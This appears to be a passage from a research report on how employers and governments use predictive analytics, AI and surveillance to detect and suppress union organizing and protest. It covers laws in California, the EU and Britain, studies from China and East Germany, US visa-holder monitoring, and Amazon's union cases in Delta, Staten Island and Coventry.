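The June version was broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) summarized this clause as applying to systems that "predict or take" adverse action. It also described a separate ban, absent from the enacted law, on "predictive behavior analysis". The ban covered any system that predicts a worker's behavior, beliefs or intentions, if the employer intended to use the result in an employment decision, including decisions about pay, schedules and work assignments. It would have prohibited a company from scoring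 its employees to choose whom to move to another shift.

The surviving clause is also weak because it protects workers from punishment "for exercising" their rights, and a worker fired because of a forecast may not have exercised any yet. However, SB 947 also forbids employers to use an automated system to violate any labor law. A company that fired workers it predicted would organize would probably violate the federal rule in *Parexel*, so it could also violate the California law.

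A site score is even less likely to be covered. SB 947 applies to automated systems that assist or replace human decisions and have a material effect on people. A score that decides which warehouse to close would probably count, but one that decides where to send a consultant might not. The clause on prediction also applies only if there is adverse action "against a worker", and a consultant's visit is hard to describe that way.

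Workers may also have trouble finding out that their employer used a score. If an employer relied primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, it must notify her and have a human corroborate the decision. It need not notify her if it used the system to transfer her or give her a worse schedule. In some cases the employer has to prove that it followed these rules, but that requirement does not extend to the clause on prediction.

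The labor commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce SB 947. Earlier versions would have required the commissioner to enforce it and let workers sue for damages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can add punitive damages. The penalty alone would barely affect the company that dismisses the three most outspoken workers at every flagged site. Three penalties would raise the cost per site from $15,000 to $16,500, which raises the chance of a drive above which the dismissals save money from 11 percent to 12 percent. The chance at a flagged site is 14 percent, so the dismissals would still save money.

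### The ban that AB 1883 lost

California's AB 1883 originally addressed the problem much more directly. The Assembly's analysis of the bill as it stood in May, *AB 1883* (2026), describes a ban on using workplace surveillance tools to infer information about workers engaging in legally protected activity. Workers and their unions could have sued employers that broke the ban. Isaac Bryan, who wrote the bill, named the Whole Foods heat map and Perceptyx's "union vulnerability index" among the tools he had in mind.

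Bryan's examples show that he wanted to cover scores for sites as well as for people. An employer might still have argued that a model built from its existing records was not a surveillance tool, since the bill defined such tools by how they collect data. It might also have argued that "engaging" did not cover workers who had not yet begun.

Legislators removed the ban before the bill passed. The final version, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer an individual's emotional state or to collect data from the nervous system. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban on inferring emotional state as applying to predictions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but the enacted text has no such limit.

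That could restrict one of the inputs to a union-risk score. If the company uses AI to rate how angry each worker sounds in her posts, it is inferring each worker's emotional state, even if it later averages the ratings for the whole site. The company could avoid the problem by counting complaints about heat without estimating how anyone feels.

AB 1331 limits where employers may use surveillance tools. CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) lists it as law from the same day. According to the governor's announcement, it bans the tools from workplace bathrooms. This may protect a few private conversations, but it does not stop an employer from scoring workers on how likely they are to organize.

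Newsom had vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that SB 7 would have prohibited employers from using automated systems to discipline workers for unionizing. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom objected to requiring notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and to broad limits on useful ones, such as a ban on relying mainly on customer ratings, which can help an employer reward good work. He wanted laws aimed at specific misuse. His objections are reasonable for much of SB 7, but they are weak against a narrow ban on predicting union activity.

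Federal law may also preempt any state ban of that kind. Under *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), states generally may not regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act arguably protects or prohibits. An employer could therefore cite *Parexel* to argue that only the National Labor Relations Board can address the firing of predicted organizers. SB 947 applies to all of a worker's legal rights, which may make it easier to defend than a law aimed only at unions.

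### The European ban for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has the clearest rule. Article 7 bars digital labor platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data to predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, including freedom of association and the right of collective bargaining and action. It also forbids platforms to infer trade union membership or to process data about workers' private conversations, including those with their representatives.

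A platform breaks the rule by making the prediction, so a food delivery company could not defend itself by showing it had treated every courier fairly. The rule probably covers some site scores too. Suppose the company ranks the districts of a city by how likely couriers there are to strike, using each courier's hours, complaints and refused orders. The ranking contains no names, but the company has still processed personal data to predict collective action. It would have a better defense if it used only data that could not be traced to individuals, such as the weather and the local unemployment rate.

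Article 7 protects both employees and self-employed people and applies from the start of recruitment. But it covers only work that a platform organizes at customers' request, at least partly online, using automated monitoring or decision-making systems. That includes a courier who takes orders through an app but not an ordinary employee in an Amazon warehouse. The European Commission estimated that about 28 million people in the EU worked through platforms in 2021, a small share of the workforce.

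EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that has not passed the necessary law may have to rely on older rules or seek compensation from the state for failing to act.

Data protection authorities enforce Article 7 and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on management by algorithm for all workers, but only the Commission can introduce such legislation.

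### Data protection and the AI Act

Employees outside platform work can still rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It treats data that reveals trade union membership as especially sensitive and forbids employers to process it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. Consent rarely helps an employer, because a worker who fears for her job cannot freely refuse.

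It is less clear whether the regulation treats a forecast of union membership the same way. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can be sensitive even if it reveals a protected fact only indirectly, such as when the name of someone's partner reveals their sexual orientation. Under that ruling, a score that in effect identifies current union members would probably be sensitive data. A score for someone who has never joined a union is harder to classify because there is no membership to reveal, but the score might still reveal their political opinions.

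Even if the forecast is not sensitive data, the company must have a lawful basis for using its employees' records, tell them why it is using the records, and not reuse the records for an incompatible purpose. Workers entered their complaints to get the fans fixed, and they would not expect the company to use those complaints to forecast a strike. Workers can also ask to see the personal data the company holds about them, which should include their scores.

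These duties also matter for site scores. A score for a building with 500 workers is usually not personal data, so no worker could request it as her own. But the GDPR does apply to the company's use of individual records to calculate the score. A company that kept the whole process secret would probably violate the regulation, even if it produced only a site score.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most workplace systems that infer emotions from biometric data, and systems that use biometric data to sort people by inferred union membership. Neither ban covers a model that predicts organizing from written complaints and sick-day records.

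The AI Act also classifies some systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behavior as high-risk. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. A system that scores each employee would probably qualify, but one that scores only whole sites might not, because it does not evaluate individuals. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

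### Britain's plan to update its blacklisting rules

Britain's blacklisting rules now protect only people with a record of union membership or activity. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers extend the rules to lists made by predictive technology, which the government expects to do in 2027. The rules could then protect a worker who has never attended a union meeting but whom software has marked as likely to organize.

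How much this helps will depend on the regulations. The existing rules cover only lists compiled so that employers could discriminate. If the new regulations do the same, the company could say it made its scores to find out who needed support, much as Amazon says about Atlas. A ranking of warehouses may also fall outside the rules because it lists buildings. In that case, Atlas would remain lawful under the blacklisting rules unless Amazon used it to make lists of people.

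British workers already have some protection against the use of such a list. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer may not treat a worker badly mainly to prevent or deter her from joining a union. She does not have to be a member already, so the act can cover a worker whose employer punishes her because of a forecast. As in the United States, she would first have to find out about the forecast. Britain also kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, including the special protection for data on union membership.

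### Ban the purpose, ban the inference, or require disclosure?

Lawmakers' main options for regulating prediction are to require employers to disclose their scores, ban scoring meant to oppose unions, or ban any estimate of who will organize.

Disclosure is the least restrictive option, and it would give workers a reason to file a complaint. Abruzzo included it in her test even for employers that had won every other argument. But telling workers that the company calculates their likelihood of joining a union could frighten them out of organizing. Employers might also ignore a disclosure requirement, as they often ignore the existing requirement to report spending on anti-union consultants. Abruzzo noted that the same reporting rules already cover some surveillance technology, including the cost of analyzing the data it collects, but an employer could argue that they don't cover a forecast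 made before any labor dispute.

A ban on scoring for an anti-union purpose would not restrict other uses of the same data, which answers many of employers' objections. A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would regulate low-risk tools, expose small firms to costly lawsuits and discourage technology that could reduce bias. Business groups opposing AB 1883 defended tools that detect unsafe driving, find theft or improve warehouse layouts, but these tools don't need to estimate whether anyone will join a union.

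An employer's purpose is hard to prove. Amazon's documents on Atlas, which mention "labour union targets", would be strong evidence. Another employer could give the same model a harmless name and say the aim was to find unhappy workers, which might be partly true.

If the law banned predicting whether workers will organize, the employer's reasons would not matter. An inspector could ask what the model estimates and which past events its makers used to train it. If the makers labeled sites by whether a union drive had followed, the model predicts organizing, whatever the company calls it. A ban would handle early detection better because the employer would break the law before singling anyone out. The inspector would still need access to the model, so the ban would work best if employers had to register such systems confidentially with a regulator.

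An employer could avoid the ban by training its model to predict resignations instead. Unhappy workers may leave or organize, so a resignation score would probably flag many of the same sites. Banning resignation scores too would stop employers from finding and fixing ordinary problems. But these scores would be less useful for opposing unions, because the distance to a union office probably has little to do with how many people quit. An employer that followed them would have as much reason to replace a bad manager at a remote store as at a store near a union office.

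## How do governments detect and prevent collective action by citizens?

Chinese citizens with a grievance sometimes travel to Beijing to petition the central government. If a petitioner on a police list of people who might threaten social stability books a train ticket to Beijing, a computer system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) cites a local official in Sichuan Province for this account. The system is part of the Golden Shield, a national surveillance project that the central government approved in 2001. The project links population records to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports.

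Governments have information and powers that employers lack. Amazon can read what workers post on its complaints board, but it doesn't know who has bought a train ticket and can't stop anyone from boarding. The most an employer can usually do is dismiss someone, while a government can arrest or deport people.

A worker can also look for another employer, which gives companies a reason not to treat staff too badly. Leaving a country is much harder, and a government can make it harder still. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that roughly 2.7 million people, about a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. The regime then built the Berlin Wall, and from 1962 to 1988 only about 0.1 percent of the population emigrated each year.

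Governments face some limits that companies do not. They cannot replace their citizens the way a firm can replace strikers, and in a democracy they need votes. The US Constitution also restricts what the government may do to people because of what they say, a limit that doesn't apply to private companies such as Amazon.

### What Chinese censors remove

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, found that China's censors mainly removed posts that could bring people together to act, whatever the posts said about the government. The researchers built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors reached them, and then checked which posts had disappeared. Across 85 topic areas, even posts with vitriolic criticism of leaders and policies were no more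 likely to be removed than other posts.

According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, when online discussion of an event surged, Chinese censors deleted a larger share of posts than usual if the event could lead to collective action, by an average of 27 percentage points. The share fell by 1 point for surges about policy and by 4 points for surges about ordinary news. Lantern also reports that during collective action events, censors deleted about 80 percent of both the posts that criticized the state and those that supported it, compared with about 10 percent on other topics. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that deletions rose sharply during the surge that followed the arrest of the dissident artist Ai Weiwei on April 3, 2011, which King attributes to the potential for protest.

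This fits Dragu and Lupu's account of how China handles online complaints, but the government may tolerate less criticism than the figures suggest. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) reexamined the finding, taking official consultations into account. Officials sometimes ask the public to comment on a policy, and the criticism they receive in response is a poor guide to how much they tolerate otherwise.

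The study is not about AI, although King and colleagues used automated text analysis to conduct it. It measures what censors deleted, so it does not show how many protests the deletions prevented.

AI has since made this kind of monitoring easier to build. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, describes a case from February 2025, when OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China. Their users had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would search social media for human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. It is unclear how well the tool worked. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) describes Chinese officials using data to anticipate protests and prevent them, though nobody outside the government can check how often their forecasts are right.

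### More arrests, less welfare

A government that wants to prevent protests can improve life for everyone or arrest the few people most likely to lead them. Xu argues that arrests are cheaper, but only if the government knows whom to arrest. A poorly informed government has to spend money on welfare for everyone, hoping that moderates will then refuse to join the radicals. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less welfare. The firm of 100 faced the same choice between giving everyone a raise and removing a few organizers.

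Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that got the Golden Shield at different times. About 40 prefectures (areas that each contain several counties) had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished it later. After 2005, counties with the finished system increased spending on public security by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more than the others, depending on the statistical method. They spent about 29 million yuan more on security than they otherwise would have, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly. Because the shortfall was larger than the extra security spending, Xu doubts that the counties had simply run out of money.

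The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners there using a US congressional commission's list of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. On average, each pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year than it would have without the cameras. That is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13 for all counties, but it adds only about 60 prisoners a year across the pilot counties. The list also leaves out anyone whose case never reached a human rights group. Even so few arrests could still prevent many protests if the police choose people whom others would have followed.

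By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Xu's evidence on public services is less convincing. Pilot counties produced about 12 percent less cotton and 5 percent less grain than expected, which Xu treats as a sign that their governments were doing less for farmers. Xu adjusted for population and industrial output, but counties chosen to demonstrate street cameras may have been turning farmland into suburbs faster than others.

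Little of this involved AI. The first phase consisted mostly of databases and ID checks, and facial recognition came to the cameras late.

### Facial recognition and later protests

The best evidence on AI comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper matches news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police and security agencies' contracts to buy facial recognition from AI companies.

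Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial recognition technology. When a prefecture had about 18 more episodes of unrest than usual in a quarter, its agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, above an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it, so officials seem to have been reacting to unrest they had not foreseen. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that bought facial recognition later hired fewer police, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

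Whether facial recognition reduced later protests is harder to measure, because the places with the most protests also buy the most of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since rain, thunder and poor visibility affect the likelihood of unrest and the police cannot control them. They used a program to select, from 18 weather measures, the conditions associated with local unrest, particularly on days with unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether those conditions produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

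Where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition technology, a typical difference between prefectures, protest-prone weather had about a quarter less effect on the number of protests. Where they had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by about half. If such weather would normally bring eight extra protests, it would bring six with the additional facial recognition and four with more cameras as well. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

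The estimate of a quarter is uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. News reports are also an imperfect record of protest in a country that censors discussion of it. If police with better technology also keep more protests out of the news, the study would overstate how many they prevent. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that the result is similar for protests and for milder events such as public demands. This eases the concern somewhat, but it seems partly inconsistent with what King and colleagues found on social media.

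Facial recognition detects people more than it predicts what they will do. Police can use it to identify new protesters, follow people they already suspect, or frighten others into staying at home. Beraja and colleagues cannot separate these effects in their study, and they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of a first security contract signed after local unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, many for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting.

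### Informers and trust

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. In the 1980s about one in every hundred East Germans informed for the Stasi, roughly ten times the density of spies that General Motors could afford in the 1930s.

Lichter and colleagues measured how Stasi surveillance affected people after Germany reunified in 1990 by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of district borders. The Stasi's district offices had decided how heavily to recruit informers, while the central government in Berlin controlled almost everything else. These counties could therefore have very different numbers of informers but otherwise be much alike.

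People later trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics where the density of informers had been one standard deviation higher, a difference of more than a third of the average. They also earned 84 euros a month less and had spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. The effect on trust was modest, at a tenth of a standard deviation. The comparison is valid only if the district borders mattered in no other way, which is plausible because officials drew them hastily in 1952.

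Organizing depends on trust, so surveillance that destroys trust may make collective action harder long after the surveillance ends. But Lichter and colleagues' result may not apply to AI. Digital surveillance doesn't rely on people informing on their friends, and Xu expects it to do less harm to social trust than informers did. People may also get used to it. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect weakens as they learn how much they can get away with. If digital surveillance does less damage to trust and economic growth, governments have less reason to limit it.

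### Monitoring of visa holders in the United States

Democracies use many of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including license plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. Democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that help a government control people, such as weak regulation and staff who ignored the rules on human review. The researchers had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. They chose systems with plenty of public documentation, so the comparison cannot show how common these problems are.

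Three American unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security on October 16, 2025, over the government's monitoring of social media. The unions are the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers. Their lawyers include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF (2025) said the monitoring had frightened citizens as well as noncitizens.

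According to EFF, the two departments have used AI and other automated tools since 2025 to search the accounts of visa holders and lawful permanent residents for views the government dislikes, so it can punish the people who express them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the complaint says the unions argue that this violates the First Amendment and the law on how federal agencies make decisions.

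The unions also say the monitoring has harmed them directly. EFF reports that many members who answered questions about it had changed what they posted, most often by avoiding criticism of the Trump administration. Many also avoided being publicly identified with their union, or went to fewer rallies and protests. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and members who felt unaffected may have been less likely to answer. Still, the accounts describe a chilling effect on union activity more directly than most studies of workplace monitoring do.

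The case first had to survive an argument about standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of lawful protest because people who only felt deterred by it had not shown a specific harm. The unions urged the judge in April to let their case continue, and in May cited a new Supreme Court ruling to support their standing (Law360, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, 2026). On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the government's request to dismiss the case (EFF, 2026). The unions can now try to prove their claims, but the judge has not yet decided whether the monitoring is legal.

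### Security arguments and the courts' answers

The U.S. government defends its checks on foreigners on security grounds. In June 2025 the State Department said it treats every visa decision as a national security decision, and that a visa is a privilege, not a right. Courts usually give officials wide discretion over who may enter the country. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court deferred to the president's judgment about security and upheld a ban on travelers from several countries.

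People can also die when governments fail to look at public posts. People openly discussed violence online before a crowd stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. *Planned in Plain Sight*, a 2023 report by the majority staff of a Senate committee, found that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had received many warnings but played down the threat.

This is a good argument for looking for threats of violence, but not for looking for critics. Officials can search for people who discuss bringing weapons to a rally without recording who opposes the government's foreign policy. Attackers are also so rare that nearly everyone flagged by a search for critics would be harmless.

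American judges have drawn a similar line. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), the Nixon administration claimed that it could wiretap domestic groups without a warrant if it thought them a threat to national security. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim, partly because governments tend to suspect their fiercest critics. But the Court did not decide whether the government needs a warrant to surveil foreign powers and their agents. Because the ruling concerned private conversations, it also gives much less protection against officials who read public posts.

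A judge applied the distinction to visas in July 2026. The State Department had adopted a policy, presented as a defense against censorship, that let it refuse or cancel visas because of certain kinds of work on content moderation, misinformation and fact-checking. Chief Judge James Boasberg, of the federal trial court in Washington, put the policy on hold on July 14, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers* (2026). Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that he thought the researchers who sued would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints. The order is temporary and does not cover the monitoring that the unions are challenging.

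### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, which may object to some uses of it. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.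 The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier able to change a model during a war could endanger soldiers. But American law lets officials read public posts and buy much personal data without a warrant, so a promise to use AI only lawfully would still allow them to watch a great many people. The dispute concerns what the Pentagon might do with Claude, and is not evidence that it has used Claude to watch Americans. One company's refusal achieves little if its competitors will sell the government the same thing.

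### Protests that surprised the state

Governments with large surveillance systems still fail to anticipate some protests. The East German regime did not expect the strikes and demonstrations that spread across the country around June 17, 1953, when the Stasi was three years old, and it expanded its network of informers afterwards. By the 1980s the Stasi was watching the population more closely than almost any other police force in history, yet the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989 after weeks of mass demonstrations.

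The Stasi probably had plenty of information about East Germany's dissidents. It would have had much more trouble learning what everyone else would do once protesters began to fill the streets, because most people did not know themselves.

Protests similarly surprised the Chinese government, which had far better technology. On November 24, 2022, an apartment fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that COVID lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Within days, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities were protesting with blank sheets of paper. No organization had called the protests, so the government had no committee to infiltrate and little planning to monitor. It dropped most of its COVID restrictions on December 7, although the spread of the virus and the cost of the lockdowns also pushed it to do so.

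Surveillance was more useful to the police once the protests had started. News reports described officers calling or visiting people whose phones had been near the demonstrations. This fits the findings of Beraja and colleagues, because a government that fails to predict one protest can still make people more afraid to join the next.

These cases show that surveillance can fail, but they say little about how often, because nobody hears about the protests it prevented.

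### From workplaces to citizens

Xu's study comes closer than any workplace research to showing that better detection leads to suppression in place of concessions. Employers have the same reason to make that switch, but the effect may be weaker in companies because an employer that holds back raises will lose some workers to competitors, while a county that holds back welfare will lose few residents.

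Identification matters more for protesters than for strikers. Employers have always been able to identify strikers from payroll records, but a protester in a crowd of 10,000 could once expect to remain anonymous. Facial recognition takes away that anonymity, which many people count on when they join a protest.

Prediction may be more useful to employers than to governments, because a union drive usually takes months, which gives an employer time to respond. A protest like the one after the Urumqi fire can form in a day or two, which leaves a government less time, and the police don't need to predict a march that its organizers have announced.

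Surveillance by the state can also weaken workers against their employers. One union member told the unions suing the US government that fear of the monitoring program had kept the member from reporting stolen wages. The employer was able to keep the money without doing any surveillance itself.

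## How can workers and citizens offset early detection?

Amazon uses a system called Atlas to rank sites by their risk of organizing, and it placed its warehouse in Delta, British Columbia, in the highest-risk tier. In November 2026 that warehouse became Amazon's first in North America with a union contract. Amazon also knew that workers were organizing on Staten Island and near Coventry, but neither group has a contract. The outcomes differed mainly because the authorities in each place had different powers.

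### The Delta warehouse

Unifor began organizing in Delta in June 2023, and the drive became public that fall. Amazon sent in its rapid response team the following February, according to the labor journalist Alex Press (2026) in *Amazon's Organizing Map*. Managers from elsewhere in Canada and the United States questioned workers one at a time. They also made "wellness check" calls to workers on leave and brought up the union.

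Workers kept signing union cards anyway. British Columbia's labor board certifies a union without a vote if 55 percent of the workers have signed, and orders a vote if 45 percent have. Phan Nay (2025) reports in *Amazon Workers Win a Union as Company's Tactics Slammed* that Unifor thought the Amazon warehouse had about 575 workers, so it needed 317 cards to avoid a vote. Unifor applied in April 2024 but withdrew when Amazon said there were 640 workers, which raised the requirement to 352. It applied again in May.

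Another 148 people also started at the Amazon warehouse between March and June, 58 more than the company had planned, although its busy season begins in August. Those 58 alone raised the number of cards needed by 32. The new workers also needed work to do. In internal messages that Press quotes, the site leader wrote "I need volumes", and he and a finance manager discussed routing 400,000 more items through the building, which would get them fifty new hires.

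Amazon said it had planned the hiring before Unifor applied. The board rejected this explanation. In July 2025 it certified the union without a vote because it thought Amazon's conduct had made it too hard to learn what the workers wanted. A month later a review panel agreed that the padding of the employee list was "sufficiently egregious" to justify the order, according to infonews.ca's *Amazon’s bid to overturn B.C. labour ruling on workers’ unionization rejected*.

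In February 2026 the board ruled that Amazon had illegally withheld a raise from workers at Delta that it gave at its other sites in the region. Unifor expected the ruling to bring the workers more than C$1 million in back pay, or about C$1,250 each. A mediator then found that Amazon wanted the union to permanently give up any right to challenge the pace of work as part of contract bargaining, according to Unifor's *Mediator finds Amazon caused first-contract impasse at YVR2*.

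On August 4 the BC labour board ordered an arbitrator to set the terms of a first contract. Amazon called its conduct ordinary hard bargaining and argued that losing the right to lock out its workers violated its freedom of expression (Wilson, 2026, *BC labour board strips Amazon of lockout right, orders arbitration*). The board accepted that a lockout could be a form of expression, but found arbitration a proportionate response to Amazon's conduct.

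The arbitrator issued the contract on November 13. It raises hourly pay to as much as C$29 by 2029, provides up to 18 weeks of severance and assigns holiday shifts by seniority, according to Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026). In ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026), Amazon says most of the terms match what workers already had and dues of up to C$1,064 in the first year could leave some worse off. Dues of C$1,064 come to about 51 cents an hour for a full-time worker, so Amazon is right about anyone whose raise is smaller.

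The contract may not last. A year after the union was certified, some employees applied to remove it. Unifor says Amazon is behind the campaign, but nobody has established this. *Inside the Amazon Decertification Campaign* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes both sides. The workers voted in July 2026, but the board sealed the ballots while it considers whether Amazon's illegal conduct taints the application. The ballots were still sealed in late November, according to the columnist Adam King in *Amazon Workers In B.C. Have Made Labour History* (2026). If the board opens them and a majority voted to leave, the contract will be void, as the law professor David Doorey points out in *The Odyssey*. Amazon has asked a court to suspend the contract in the meantime.

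Amazon's best objection is that the workers have never approved the contract and that nobody has counted a vote on the union. But the board held no vote in 2025 because of Amazon's conduct.

### Staten Island and Coventry

Workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island voted to unionize in April 2022. The National Labor Relations Board has ordered Amazon to bargain, but Amazon is still fighting the union's certification in court. Even if the union wins, it may not get a contract, because the Supreme Court held in *H.K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970) that the Board can order a company to negotiate but cannot make it accept any particular term. British Columbia's labour board, by contrast, can send a first-contract dispute to an arbitrator.

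At Coventry, the GMB union withdrew its first application for recognition in 2023 after Amazon said the warehouse had about 2,700 workers, nearly twice the union's estimate. The union lost the recognition vote in July 2024 by 28 votes and could not apply again for three years. *Amazon workers in coventry* (Redman, 2026) repeats reports that Amazon had hired many new staff before the vote and handed out leaflets with QR codes that generated emails resigning from the union. Amazon denied hiring people to block the union, and no British authority made a finding like the one in Delta.

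Prediction had little to do with any of these outcomes, because Amazon could see the organizing directly. At Delta, it had known about the drive for months before the first application. Its advantage there was that it controlled how many people worked in the building, and it lost that advantage because the board could examine its messages and hiring plans.

These are also drives that lasted long enough to reach the authorities. The sites that Amazon only expected to organize are a better test of prediction, and Press names five. One, in Riverside, California, had a score of 223, the lowest of the Tier 2 sites in the documents, and workers there have since walked out three times. Another, in Bessemer, Alabama, had already held two union votes, so listing it was hardly a forecast. Press does not follow up on the other three. One correct prediction does not establish how accurate Atlas is, but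 the Riverside walkouts show that a warning does not always allow a company to prevent collective action.

### How strong does a remedy have to be?

Certification without a vote can deter an employer even if boards seldom order it. Take the firm of 100 again, with a 40 percent chance of a union that would cost it $2,000 a day. Suppressing the drive had an expected cost of $500 a day, and a small raise for everyone cost $660. Now suppose that a labor board sometimes catches the suppression and certifies the union anyway. If c is the chance of this, suppression costs

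500 + 1,600c

dollars a day. Once c exceeds 10 percent, the raise is cheaper. In the United States, where the usual penalty is a notice and some back pay, suppression would remain the better choice for the firm.

Boards may not order such certifications often enough. Canadian Lawyer's *BC labour board's certification of Amazon union represents rare move for province* describes the Delta order as unusual. An employer can also close the site. After workers at an Amazon warehouse in Laval, Quebec, unionized, the company shut all seven of its facilities in the province and laid off thousands of people. Amazon said the union was not the reason. It was still challenging the union at the closed Laval warehouse in October 2026, when a court rejected one of its motions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec Superior Court rejects Amazon's unionization-related challenge* (2026).

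### Keeping conversations private

The simplest way to avoid detection is to talk in person and leave no record, but this is slow. Suppose ten organizers in a warehouse of 800 people each have three long conversations a week. They would need 27 weeks to reach everyone, and if half the workforce leaves each year, about 30 percent of the original workers would have left by then.

Group chats let people organize faster, and encrypted apps such as Signal prevent the company that runs the service from reading messages. Encryption does not help if the employer owns the phone or if a member shows the messages to a manager. If each member has a 1 percent chance of leaking the messages, a group of five has a 5 percent chance of a leak, and a group of 100 has a 63 percent chance. Private channels therefore protect organizers best at the start, when the group is small and the employer could stop it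 most easily.

Nobody appears to have measured whether union drives that stay offline succeed more often, but the evidence that talking in person persuades people is better. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that a visit from a canvasser raised voter turnout by about nine percentage points among the people it reached, while phone calls had no clear effect. Voting is much safer than joining a union drive, so the effect on workers could be smaller.

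Protesters can conceal more than workers can, because the police may not know who they are. In Hong Kong in 2019, many covered their faces and paid cash for train tickets so that their travel cards would not record the trip. The protests continued for months, and the government withdrew the extradition bill that had prompted them. But it also banned masks at protests, and in 2020 a national security law imposed by Beijing made most protest too dangerous. An employer can ban masks at work but has no such power over what workers do at home.

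### Contract clauses on monitoring

Unions can negotiate limits on surveillance. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS generally prevents the company from firing a driver for a first offense when tracking data is the only evidence, unless the driver was dishonest. Under a 1997 National Labor Relations Board decision, American employers must bargain with an existing union before installing hidden cameras.

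It is hard to tell how much such clauses help. Hertel-Fernandez argues that union contracts protect workers, but in his 2024 survey for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization, 85 percent of unionized workers reported being monitored, compared with 64 percent of other workers. This may be because some contracts require employers to disclose monitoring. If employers monitored 85 percent of both groups, about a quarter of the monitored nonunion workers would not know about it.

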